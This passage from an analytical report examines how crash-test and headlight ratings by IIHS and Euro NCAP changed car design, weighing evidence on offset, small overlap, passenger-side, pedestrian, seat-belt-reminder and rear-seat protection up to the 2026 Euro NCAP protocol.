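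IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In frontal tests its engineers consider the dummy's sensor readings, how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement, and how far the structure was pushed into the passenger compartment (intrusion). The original government stars depended only on sensor readings. IIHS objects that a dummy of one size in one position can record good readings in a crushed compartment where a person sitting differently would be hurt. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2005) that it had no objective method for converting a given amount of intrusion into a number of injuries. A regulator needs such a method because it must be able to defend its measurements against a manufacturer whose car has failed, whereas a rating body can rely on its engineers' judgement.

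The Top Safety Pick award combines the separate grades. The first awards went to cars with top ratings in front, side and rear tests, and IIHS later added a higher tier, Top Safety Pick+. A car has to meet every criterion, so a manufacturer whose car misses only one has a strong reason to fix it. IIHS also keeps tightening the criteria. From 2013 to 2015 a car could win the award with an acceptable small overlap rating, but from 2016 it needed a good one, according to *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims. The most recent changes, for 2026, concern crash avoidance.

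### The offset test of 1995

In the 40 mph offset test, the driver's side of the car hits a barrier faced with aluminium honeycomb. The honeycomb makes the forces similar to those in a collision between two cars of the same weight, each travelling at just under 40 mph. At first about half of the cars earned marginal or poor ratings, and more were poor than good, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Since model year 2013 virtually all have earned good ratings.

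That took about 18 years. Small overlap ratings made a similar climb in about 11, perhaps partly because the award, which did not exist in 1995, gave manufacturers another reason to hurry. HLDI finds a larger difference among rated cars on the road, where the share with a good rating rose by 1.9 percentage points a year for the offset test and 6.2 for the small overlap test. But the offset figure is an average over 23 years, including several in which nearly every new car already had a good rating, so it understates the early pace. Older cars also stay in use for a long time. In 2018, 64 per cent of all registered vehicles had a good offset rating.

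Manufacturers had some reason to expect a law. In September 1996 members of Congress negotiating the transport budget directed NHTSA to work towards an offset standard, and NHTSA listed one in its regulatory plans for 2000 and 2001. The European Union adopted an offset requirement in December 1996, and Australia followed in 1998, so companies that sold the same model abroad had to design for a similar crash. However, the European legal test ran at 35 mph, which NHTSA found to be the easiest of the three speeds it tried, and a car could pass it and still do badly at 40 mph. The prospect of a law may have helped in the late 1990s, but it cannot account for the whole improvement, because the first ratings came out before Congress acted and scores were still improving after NHTSA gave up the rule in 2005.

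NHTSA dropped the mandate because it suspected that better scores came partly from changes that made vehicles more dangerous to people in other vehicles. For each of six models whose IIHS ratings had improved, it crashed an older and a redesigned version into a 1997 Honda Accord, with both vehicles moving at 35 mph. The redesigned version caused a higher head injury reading in the Accord's driver dummy in five of the six pairs, and a higher chest reading in four. The pattern was weaker for passenger cars than for sport utility vehicles (SUVs). Claims Journal (2005) reported that NHTSA had also seen signs that some manufacturers were making front ends more rigid to do well in the test.

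Six pairs of vehicles, each vehicle crashed once, make a small sample, and a redesign can change a car's weight and shape as well as its stiffness. IIHS called the fear unsubstantiated and wanted the mandate immediately. Manufacturers generally shared NHTSA's concern and asked for more research, which also spared them a new requirement. Still, a barrier test measures only how well a car protects its occupants, so making it less dangerous to others does not improve its rating.

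IIHS's main evidence that its ratings reflected drivers' risk of death in real crashes was *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005). When a car rated good and a similar car rated poor collided head-on, the odds of dying were about 74 per cent lower for the driver of the good one, with a wide confidence interval of 28 to 91 per cent. Across all collisions between two rated vehicles, the difference fell to 34 per cent and was not statistically significant. IIHS reports that drivers of cars rated acceptable or marginal were about 45 per cent less likely to die than drivers of the poor-rated cars they hit, and that the researchers controlled for vehicle weight and for the drivers' age and sex.

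NHTSA was not convinced by Farmer's results. It argued that the good cars might also have been newer, or heavier within their class, and pointed out that cars rated good had higher death rates in frontal crashes than those rated acceptable or marginal. This casts doubt on the ranking of the upper grades, but matters less for the comparison between good and poor. In a later IIHS analysis of 14 years of crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Like the studies of the government's early frontal ratings, Farmer's results are better evidence that the test identified dangerous cars than that it could tell a good car from a fairly good one.

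### A narrower crash

By the end of the 2000s, people in top-rated cars were still dying in frontal crashes. In a sample of serious frontal crashes that IIHS investigated, only 6 per cent of the occupants had been in full-width impacts like the government's test, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good offset ratings were small overlap crashes, in which only the outer corner of the front hits something, such as a tree or another car.

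In the small overlap test, introduced in 2012, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier five feet high with 25 per cent of the car's width. The barrier usually misses the frame rails, the two long beams that absorb most of the energy in other frontal crashes. In the trials for *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, the wheel, the suspension and the pillar that holds the door hinges took the main load instead. The cars also slid sideways, so the dummy moved towards the door while the steering wheel moved towards the middle of the car. In most cases the dummy barely touched the front airbag.

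In the first small overlap front tests, only about 10 per cent of vehicles were rated good and 40 per cent were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

In *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) examined how engineers had redesigned cars. Every redesign strengthened the passenger compartment. Some manufacturers also added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, so that it glances off. A few changed the structure under the front wing to absorb energy. In eight models tested before and after redesign, intrusion fell by between 6 and 45 centimetres.

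The changes had side effects. A car that glances off loses less speed, but its dummy moves further towards the door. A heavily reinforced compartment keeps its shape but stops more abruptly. In three cases the manufacturer had not adjusted the belts and airbags enough to compensate, and the dummy's risk of injury was higher than in the old design.

The reinforcement itself could be cheap. In *Structural Countermeasure/Research Program*, a study for NHTSA, Singh, Ganesan and colleagues (2018) used computer simulations to design changes that would improve a 2014 Chevrolet Silverado pickup's performance in the small overlap test. They estimated that the changes would add 9 kilograms and $17.35 to each vehicle. Even a modest commercial benefit from a better rating would cover that cost, but the estimate applies to one model, and a redesign may still take a long time.

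No law anywhere explains these changes. Four years after the test began, IIHS was still the only organisation running it. NHTSA was considering an oblique frontal test, in which a barrier on wheels hits the car at an angle, for its ratings rather than for a federal standard.

By 2023 nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that, between 2012 and 2020, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, and drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11 per cent less likely. A 5 per cent difference for marginal vehicles was not statistically significant. These figures cover all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify small overlap crashes. If small overlap crashes cause about a quarter of the deaths, and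 a good rating reduces risk only in those crashes, then a 12 per cent reduction overall means that it roughly halves the risk in them. The similar results for good and acceptable vehicles give less support to the award's exclusion, since 2016, of cars rated acceptable.

### The side that nobody tested

IIHS ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. In 2016 it took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the other side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the grades that the passenger side would have earned:

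| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the maximum intrusion was 13 inches greater on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that these two models had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. Their manufacturers had probably used stronger metal, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side, which can't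 be seen from outside.

This is unusually good evidence that a rating changes designs, because almost the only difference between the two sides of a car was whether they were tested. The same company built both sides in the same year, under the same laws, for the same buyers and at the same steel prices. A general trend towards stronger cars should have strengthened both sides.

A difference between the two sides could have other causes. Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, since the mounts for the pedals and steering column also stiffen the driver's footwell, and the gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be chance. A manufacturer might also protect the driver first because that seat is always occupied. But when IIHS ran the older 40 per cent offset test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, the IIHS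 engineer who led the research, explained that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries that drive on the left run the offset test on the right-hand side of the car. The RAV4's passenger side was weak in a type of crash that nobody had been testing on that side.

IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, according to David Zuby, its chief research officer, so they had not cheated. But buyers who saw a good rating could not know that it applied only to the driver's seat. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

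IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a poor or marginal structure. The most common fault was now the airbag, which did not reliably protect the passenger's head in five cars. These were different kinds of vehicle from the 2016 group, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In April 2018, however, five of seven small SUVs also earned good ratings, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018). But the Forester kept its marginal grade through model year 2018.

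Many of these ratings rest on crash tests that the manufacturers ran themselves. If a car already had a good driver-side rating, its manufacturer could send IIHS video and data from a passenger-side test that followed the IIHS procedure. IIHS would then assign the grade and carry out occasional audits. This let more models compete for the award than IIHS had time to test, but it made the ratings somewhat less independent.

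### Measuring headlights on the road

American law has regulated headlights since 1968, but its requirements cover the lamp itself more than how well it lights the road. The federal standard, FMVSS 108, sets minimum and maximum intensities at fixed angles from the lamp. It does not require manufacturers to aim the lamp correctly on the car, and it uses the same angles for a low sports car and a tall pickup. Brumbelow (2021) says in *Lighting the way* that these requirements have hardly changed since they took effect. The one notable recent amendment, in 2022, allowed but did not require adaptive driving beams, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. Manufacturers therefore did not have to improve their headlights to prepare for the amendment.

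IIHS tests the headlights on the car, aimed as the buyer would receive them. At night a driver takes the car down a straight road and around four curves, while sensors 25 centimetres above the ground measure the light at the edges of the road or lane. The result is the distance at which the light still reaches 5 lux, slightly more than at the end of twilight on a clear day. Another sensor, at the eye level of an oncoming driver, measures glare from the low beams. IIHS converts any shortfall in distance, and any excess glare, into demerits:

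| Rating | Demerits |
|---|---|
| Good | 10 or fewer |
| Acceptable | Up to 20 |
| Marginal | Up to 30 |
| Poor | More than 30 |

The low beams without excessive glare were all legal, but the distance they lit along the right edge of the straight road ranged from 38 to 141 metres, depending on the car. At 50 mph, a car covers 38 metres in 1.7 seconds and 141 metres in 6.3 seconds.

The first ratings, in March 2016, covered 82 headlight systems on 31 midsize cars. Only one system, available on the Toyota Prius v, was rated good. Ten of the cars were sold only with headlights rated poor, according to Automotive World's *First-ever IIHS headlight ratings show most need improvement* (2016). A fairer starting point is the 4 per cent of systems rated good across all vehicles that IIHS tested in 2015 and 2016. That share rose to about 51 per cent for model year 2025, according to IIHS's *Headlight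 complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven't increased* (2025), and was 46 per cent for 2026, according to Brumbelow's *Headlights*. Another 17 per cent of the 2026 systems were rated marginal or poor.

These percentages are shares of headlight systems, not of cars sold. In the early years a manufacturer could offer good headlights on the most expensive version of a model and poor ones on the version most people bought. The 2018 Hyundai Kona, for example, had good LED lamps on its top versions and poor halogen lamps on the cheaper ones. In 2017 a model needed only one good or acceptable headlight option to qualify for the Top Safety Pick+ award. In 2020 IIHS began to require good or acceptable headlights on every version for the award.

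Manufacturers responded within a year, often by withdrawing the worse headlights. IIHS (2020) lists ten models, including the Honda Accord and the Toyota Highlander, that moved up to the higher award for 2021 after their manufacturers dropped or changed headlights rated poor or marginal. Between 2019 and 2021 the number of headlight systems per model fell by 17 per cent. Manufacturers also changed nearly 200 systems in the middle of a model year to win an award, according to IIHS (2021). They still make such changes. The 2027 Kia Telluride qualifies only if it was built after June 2026, when headlights rated good replaced those rated marginal.

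### Whether better-rated headlights prevent crashes

Brumbelow compared the headlight ratings with police records of about 44,000 single-vehicle nighttime crashes in 11 states. He left glare out of the ratings because it affects other drivers. Better headlights often come on more expensive cars, whose owners may drive differently, so he also counted each model's daylight crashes and looked for a reduction at night beyond any in daylight.

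The precaution was necessary because each reduction of 10 demerits, about one grade, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer crashes per mile even in daylight, when headlights can have made little difference. At night the crash rate fell by a further 4.6 per cent (confidence interval 2.1 to 7.0 per cent), and he attributes this additional reduction to the lights. Compared with poor headlights, acceptable ones reduced the night-time crash rate by about 15 per cent and marginal ones by about 10 per cent.

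The estimate IIHS publicizes most, a 19 per cent reduction for good headlights, is the least certain of the three. Only 1.6 per cent of the crashes involved vehicles with good headlights, and the confidence interval runs from a 38 per cent reduction to a 6 per cent increase. The evidence for the often-quoted 23 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes is weaker still. A real benefit is likely, because results improve steadily from poor to marginal to acceptable headlights. But Brumbelow measured crashes, not deaths, so his comment in the press release that the improvements "are saving lives" goes beyond his data.

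### Would cheaper LEDs have done it anyway?

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were replacing halogen bulbs in headlights over the same years, for reasons that had little to do with IIHS. LEDs use less energy, last longer and give designers more freedom. Fleet Management Weekly reported that suppliers were trying to make LED headlights cheap enough to be standard equipment well before the first ratings. According to DVN, a trade publication on vehicle lighting, LEDs became the normal choice because manufacturers used the look of their lamps to identify the brand. By June 2021 no vehicle with halogen low beams had earned a good rating, so the switch to LEDs would have raised the share of good systems even if no manufacturer had cared about the test.

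But the switch to LEDs alone cannot account for the whole rise. Only 23 per cent of vehicles with LED low beams had earned a good rating by June 2021. If every halogen lamp had been replaced by an LED of that quality, about 23 per cent of systems would be good, half the share for 2026 models. The other half may not all be due to IIHS, because LEDs might have improved further without any ratings. IIHS also says that its programme led manufacturers to use LEDs on more models, so the switch was not wholly independent of the ratings.

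The fall in glare is harder to explain by the change in technology. Brighter lamps should dazzle more people unless they are aimed carefully, yet the share of systems with excessive glare fell from 21 per cent for 2017 models to 5 per cent for 2026 models. The 2022 Mitsubishi Outlander went from poor to good without new lamps because Mitsubishi, trying to win the award, re-aimed the headlights to reduce glare. Genesis offered to adjust the headlights of G80s it had already sold, free of charge, so that the model would qualify. Cheap LEDs probably account for much of the extra light on the road, but they give companies no reason to re-aim the headlights of finished cars.

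## Euro NCAP's stars for occupants, pedestrians and seat belt reminders

The passenger's side of the Toyota RAV4 was weak in a small overlap crash because nobody had tested it. Euro NCAP's early history suggests that even testing and publishing a score may not be enough to make carmakers improve a design. From 1997, Euro NCAP separately rated how well a car protected its occupants and how badly it would injure a pedestrian. Over the next decade, occupant scores rose steeply but pedestrian scores barely improved.

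### A British proposal

In the mid-1990s, more than 45,000 people a year died on the EU's roads, and about two thirds of fatal and serious car crashes were frontal. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory led European research into new front and side crash tests. The researchers concluded that adopting the tests could prevent tens of thousands of deaths, according to *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, an article by Global NCAP, which promotes rating programmes worldwide.

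TRL also suggested using crash tests to compare cars publicly. The UK Department of Transport took up the idea in 1995 and discussed it with other European countries, according to Euro NCAP's *Creating a market for safety* (2005). The American ratings were one model. *Tjugo år med Euro NCAP* (2018), a presentation for the programme's anniversary by Anders Lie of the Swedish Transport Administration, also mentions the crash tests run by magazines such as *Auto Motor und Sport*. Lie cites a 1994 conference paper which argued that the law lagged well behind the best cars on sale and that cars differed widely in safety.

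The ratings and Europe's crash-test laws therefore have a common origin. The EU adopted its offset crash requirement only two months before the first ratings came out. Welsh, Frampton and colleagues (2006) evaluated the laws and the ratings together in *Policy evaluation programme vehicle safety standards*, a review of British vehicle safety policy commissioned by the government. This makes it harder to separate their effects than it was for the IIHS tests, which no US mandate followed.

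By 2009 Euro NCAP's member governments included those of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Catalonia, according to *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), a report by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels. Manufacturers have no vote on the star thresholds. The group that wrote the current thresholds had a chairman from Germany's federal road research institute and no member from a car company, according to Euro NCAP (2023).

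Manufacturers pay for many of the tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, whoever nominates a model pays for the tests, and a manufacturer can nominate its own. A manufacturer cannot avoid a bad result just by not nominating a model, because a Euro NCAP member may pay for the tests if the model is still unrated six months after the first cars are registered.

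### The first results and the rise in occupant scores

On 4 February 1997, Euro NCAP published results for seven small hatchbacks. The frontal test resembled the offset test that IIHS had introduced two years earlier. The worst car, the Rover 100, earned one star. According to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, the front of the car's interior caved in, the ignition switch struck the dummy's leg, and the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar.

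Rover withdrew the Rover 100 within months. What Car? says the results had put buyers off but gives no sales figures. The car was an updated version of a model launched in 1980, so it was probably near the end of its life anyway.

*AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), an article by the British motoring organisation The AA, reports that manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that nobody could make a four-star car. The Volvo S40 earned four stars, then the top mark, five months later, in July 1997. This shows that the manufacturers were wrong about what was possible, but not that the ratings had changed a design, because five months is far too short to design a car.

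Later results gave stronger evidence of an effect. Euro NCAP added a fifth star, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn it, helped by curtain airbags and front belts that limit the load on the chest. According to ETSC, the average car had two stars for occupant protection when the programme began. By 2008, 53 per cent of new cars sold in the EU had five stars and 31 per cent had four. Among new cars whose models Euro NCAP had tested, about 90 per cent had four or five.

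These figures slightly overstate the change. Euro NCAP usually tested the best-selling version of each model, and ETSC applied the result to most other versions, some of which had less equipment. From 2002 a car could also gain up to three points for seat belt reminders, which don't make the car itself stronger.

EU law is the main alternative explanation for the improvement. Every new model eventually had to pass the offset crash test, and ETSC credits both the law and consumer demand. But the legal test was 5 mph slower than Euro NCAP's, and the manufacturer of a car that only just passed had no legal reason to raise it from three stars to five. The law may explain much of the early improvement in the worst cars, while the ratings better explain the competition at the top.

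Fleet buyers strengthened that competition in some countries. The Swedish Road Administration required five stars for occupant protection in any car that its staff rented, and other public bodies and companies copied the rule. Sweden then required all government bodies to buy or rent only five-star cars. In 2008 more than 60 per cent of new cars sold in each of Sweden, Ireland and Norway had five stars. Volvo and Saab's long emphasis on safety also contributed to the Swedish figure.

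### Pedestrians, rated separately

The same organisation tested the same models for pedestrian protection and published those results too. Laboratories fired dummy parts at the bonnet and bumper to measure how badly the car would injure someone it hit. ETSC's figures for new cars sold in the EU in 2008 show how far the two ratings had diverged:

| | Occupants | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 53% | 0% |
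| Four stars | 31% | 0% |
| Three stars | 7% | 21% |
| Two stars | 1% | 42% |
| One star | 0% | 29% |
| Average share of available points | 88% | 36% |

The percentages of points for occupants and pedestrians are not directly comparable, since the pedestrian test may have been harder. The change over time is more informative. On the scale used in 2008, two stars meant roughly a quarter to just under half of the points. The average car's occupant score rose from that range to the upper part of the four-star range. For pedestrians, no car in the first group scored more than two stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Eleven years later, the average pedestrian score was still in the two-star range.

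Self-interest is the obvious explanation for why pedestrian protection lagged behind occupant protection. Buyers who pay for a stronger passenger compartment benefit from it themselves, while a softer bonnet protects strangers. About 10,000 pedestrians a year were dying on European roads, but few of them had any say in which cars drivers bought. Manufacturers could also advertise five stars for occupants without mentioning the pedestrian result.

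Sweden had one of the highest shares of cars with five stars for occupants but came second to last in Europe for cars with three pedestrian stars. The Swedish Road Administration's rules for short rentals did not mention pedestrians, and its rules for rentals of more than six months required only two pedestrian stars. But the ranking of countries reflects car size as well as buyers' priorities. Swedes bought large cars, which tended to score well for occupants and badly for pedestrians, while southern and eastern Europeans bought more small cars, which tended to do the opposite.

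Claes Tingvall, then chairman of Euro NCAP, told ETSC that the market had responded to safety information in a way that regulation could never achieve. That was a fair description of the occupant scores, but the market had barely responded to the pedestrian scores.

### One overall rating

In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate stars with one overall rating that covered adult occupants, child occupants, pedestrians and a new category, safety assist. Safety assist included equipment such as seat belt reminders and electronic stability control, which became practically essential for five stars. A car needed a minimum score in each category, so a manufacturer that wanted to advertise five stars could no longer ignore pedestrian protection. Euro NCAP raised the requirements over the next three years.

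The change did not work immediately. Four of the first six cars tested under the new system earned five stars, but ETSC reported that only the Subaru Impreza, which earned four, protected pedestrians well. The early minimum for pedestrian protection was evidently too low to make carmakers redesign their cars.

Scores are now much higher. In 15 of the results Euro NCAP published in November 2025, the score for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranged from 65 to 85 per cent and averaged 78. The same cars averaged 83 per cent for adult occupants. The gap between the two scores was about five percentage points, down from 52 in 2008.

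Part of that improvement comes from a change in what Euro NCAP measures. The newer score covers cyclists as well as pedestrians and includes points for braking automatically before hitting them, so a car can gain points without a softer front end. Euro NCAP seems to have worried about this, because under its 2026 rules a car must earn at least 10 of the 20 points for the impact tests before it can earn any for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists ahead of it.

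In January 2009, the year the rating changed, an EU regulation set new requirements for pedestrian protection. It made brake assist, which adds force when a driver brakes hard, compulsory on new vehicles to compensate for relaxing some of the impact limits. Manufacturers would have had to do some work on the fronts of their cars even if Euro NCAP had kept the separate stars. But the law required only a pass, and scores of about 80 per cent under a rating designed to demand more than the law suggest that the stars had some further effect. To measure that effect, researchers would need the impact scores alone, year by year, and the dates when each model had to meet the regulation.

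### Seat belt reminders and the back seat

Seat belt reminders offer a cleaner test, because ETSC was still urging the EU to make them compulsory in 2009. From 2002 Euro NCAP gave a car one bonus point for a reminder on the driver's seat, two for the front seats and three for all seats. The reminder had to be standard equipment and use both a light and a sound. A car needed 33 points for five stars, so one with 32 points from the crash tests could earn the fifth star by adding a reminder for the driver, which was probably cheaper than most structural changes.

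About 56 per cent of new cars in the EU had a seat belt reminder for the driver in 2005, and 70 per cent did in 2008. The rise is consistent with the incentive, but ETSC gives no figure from before 2002, so it is impossible to tell whether reminders spread faster once they earned points. As is usual with new equipment, they were much more common on expensive cars. In 2008, 97 per cent of executive cars had one for the driver, compared with 68 per cent of small hatchbacks. Only 13 per cent of new cars had reminders on all seats, although these earned the full three points.

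The reminders probably saved lives, since belts prevent so many deaths. ETSC estimated that universal belt use would have prevented another 4,700 deaths in the EU in 2007. Lie's slides give the effect of reminders as an 82 per cent increase in belt use, plus or minus 9 points. Most Europeans in front seats already wore belts, so the figure must mean that about four fifths of the people who would otherwise have gone unbelted wore a belt.

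The evidence that ratings changed equipment is stronger for rear seat belts. An ordinary belt locks in a crash and holds the person with whatever force the crash produces. A pretensioner tightens the belt at the start of the crash, and a load limiter then lets out a little webbing to keep the force on the chest below a set level. In 2015 Euro NCAP began rating the protection of rear-seat occupants in frontal crashes. By 2020 almost all European cars had both devices in the back, according to *Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics for the Moderate Overlap Frontal Evaluation*, by IIHS researchers Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian.

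In the United States, neither the federal standards, nor the government's ratings, nor IIHS assessed rear-seat occupants in frontal crashes until IIHS recently changed its offset test. Edwards and her colleagues crashed 32 vehicles from the American market, of model years 2017 to 2022, with a dummy the size of a small woman in the back seat:

| Rear belt | Vehicles | Peak shoulder belt force (kN) | Head injury criterion (15 ms) |
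|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 6.0 to 8.3 | 433 to 1,393 |
| Load limiter only | 1 | 6.4 | not given separately |
| Pretensioner and load limiter | 14 | 3.4 to 5.5 | 222 to 598 |

More than half of the 32 vehicles had ordinary belts, including the Honda CR-V, the Mazda CX-5 and the Hyundai Tucson, whose manufacturers also sell cars in Europe and so had access to the technology. Cost and general technical progress should have affected both markets similarly. IIHS did not choose the vehicles at random, and the count does not measure shares of sales, but the difference from Europe, where almost every car had the technology, is too large for sampling to explain.

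By 2008 every new car in the United States had pretensioners and load limiters in the front seats, where the crash tests had always placed dummies. More than a decade later, many of the same manufacturers still left them out of the back seats. As with the untested passenger's side in the small overlap crash, protection lagged where the tests had no dummy. The front seats are occupied far more often, which gives manufacturers another reason to start there, but it does not explain why European back seats caught up within five years of the new test.

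### Whether more stars meant fewer deaths

Lie and Tingvall compared the stars with real crashes in 2002. Like Kahane in the United States, they used collisions between two cars to reduce the effect of differences between drivers. The researchers sort the collisions by who was injured. If both drivers were injured in A collisions, only the driver of the rated car in B, and only the other driver in C, then:

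Relative risk = (A + B) / (A + C)

Suppose that both drivers were injured in 20 collisions, only the driver of the rated car in 40, and only the other driver in 60. Drivers of the rated car were then injured in 60 collisions and the other drivers in 80. The relative risk is 60 / 80, or 0.75, so drivers of the rated car were 25 per cent less likely to be injured than the drivers they collided with. Repeating the calculation for each group of cars shows whether those with more stars had a lower relative risk.

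Just Auto reported that the risk of death or serious injury was about 30 per cent lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. Anders Kullgren of the Swedish insurer Folksam, Lie and Tingvall repeated the comparison in 2010, when five-star cars had become common. According to Lie's slides, the risk of death was almost 70 per cent lower in cars with high scores than in cars with low ones. Sweden has few road deaths, so any estimate based on deaths alone is imprecise.

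The method can make a car with a stiffer front look safer even when the total number of injuries has not fallen. Such a car may protect its own driver partly by injuring the other one, which raises C. Weight has a similar effect, and the Dutch road safety institute SWOV considers the exact benefit of Euro NCAP hard to determine because the ratings leave out differences in weight. The study was also not independent of Euro NCAP, since Tingvall chaired the organization and both he and Lie worked for a Swedish agency that belonged to it. Still, the results agree with the American studies, in which badly rated cars were clearly more dangerous.

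Estimates of total lives saved deserve much less confidence. ETSC calculated that better occupant protection had prevented about 10,640 deaths in the EU over ten years. It assumed that going from four stars to five reduces the risk of death by 12 per cent, and that new cars make up 7 per cent of the fleet and are involved in 7 per cent of crashes.

The 12 per cent comes from the 2002 study. The first five-star car appeared only in 2001, so the study can have included hardly any, and the figure must be mostly an extrapolation from lower ratings. Compounded from two stars to five, it gives a 32 per cent reduction in risk, less than half the reduction that Kullgren later found. ETSC may therefore have underestimated the benefit of safer cars. But its total covers every improvement in occupant protection, including those that the law required, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

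In 2017, on Euro NCAP's twentieth anniversary, the AA claimed that 78,000 lives had been saved. For that total to be consistent with ETSC's figure, Euro NCAP would have had to save more than six times as many people in its second decade as in its first. The total is plausible only if it also counts lives saved by laws, better roads and other causes.

### The 2026 protocol

Euro NCAP has repeatedly tightened its tests, making its stars much harder to earn, but five-star ratings have remained common. According to Lie, 71 per cent of cars sold in Europe in the first nine months of 2017 had five stars. The share was similar in the United States, where 73 per cent of models had five stars in 2020, although the American rating had changed only once.

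The largest revision since 2009 took effect in 2026. It groups the tests into four stages, each worth 100 points. Safe Driving covers equipment that helps the driver stay attentive and within the speed limit. Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and steering, Crash Protection covers the traditional crash tests, and Post-crash Safety covers rescue. The weakest stage largely determines the stars. The minimum for five stars rises in steps:

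| Stage | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-crash Safety | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A car that falls short in one stage can use up to five surplus points from a neighbouring stage, but points cannot be transferred between Safe Driving and Crash Protection. An excellent structure therefore cannot make up for poor driver monitoring.

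Euro NCAP made several of the changes in response to complaints from drivers. Euro NCAP (2025) said it would test driver aids on public roads as well as on the track, because people find many of them annoying. On a 2,000 km drive, the BMW iX3 correctly identified changes in speed-limit signs 86 per cent of the time and the ZEEKR 7GT 79 per cent, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). The crash tests now also represent a wider range of body sizes.

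The change that attracted the most attention concerns touchscreens. Euro NCAP now awards points for physical controls for the indicators, wipers, hazard lights, horn and emergency call, so that drivers can find them without looking away from the road. Results from Euro NCAP (2026) and from iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026) show how little those points have mattered so far:

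| Model | Score for controls | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 100% | 73% | 83% | 5 |
| GEELY E2 | 80% | 79% | 72% | 5 |
| CUPRA Raval | 80% | 58% | 66% | 4 |
| ZEEKR 7GT | 20% | 79% | 89% | 5 |
| AION UT | 20% | 66% | 74% | 5 |
| Leapmotor B05 | 0% | 66% | 77% | 5 |

Controls are worth only 5 of the 100 points in Safe Driving. The Leapmotor scored zero for them and still exceeded the 2026 minimum by six points. In October 2026, Auto Świat's *Euro NCAP kontroluje przyciski w autach. Porównała model niemiecki z chińskim* reported that Chinese brands had so far ignored the new scores.

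The incentive to fit physical controls will grow as the minimum rises. At 70 points, the Leapmotor's 66 would no longer be enough, and physical controls would be one of the cheaper ways to make up the difference. But a car that scores well elsewhere can still do without them. If the six cars kept their present scores under the 2028 minimums, only the ZEEKR would keep five stars, by borrowing a point from Crash Avoidance, even though it has one of the worst scores for controls.

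European manufacturers have brought back some buttons, and the new Audi Q7 earned full marks for its main controls. iMagazine says Audi returned to buttons because of earlier criticism of its cars. Volkswagen had also restored some physical buttons before the new tests began, according to Evo's *Buttons could replace touch controls in cars thanks to new Euro NCAP*. Drivers' dislike of touchscreens would probably have brought back some buttons without any rating.

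### The complaint about cost

In April 2025 the heads of Citroën and Dacia argued in Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars* that Euro NCAP's tests were making cheap cars harder to build. Thierry Koskas of Citroën said that he saw no need to go beyond the law, and that the previous C3, once a four-star car, would now get no stars. Denis Le Vot of Dacia said that his company was not chasing stars. Its Duster, the cheapest sport utility vehicle in Britain at £18,000, had three stars.

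The minimum for each category strengthens this complaint, because the same rule that stopped manufacturers from neglecting pedestrians can make a car look much worse than its crash protection. According to Auto Express' *One-star Euro NCAP rating for new Dacia Jogger doesn’t faze manufacturer*, a Dacia manager said that the seven-seat Jogger had lost only a few per cent of its score over an electronic feature, but that this had reduced the whole car to one star. A five-seat version would have earned two.

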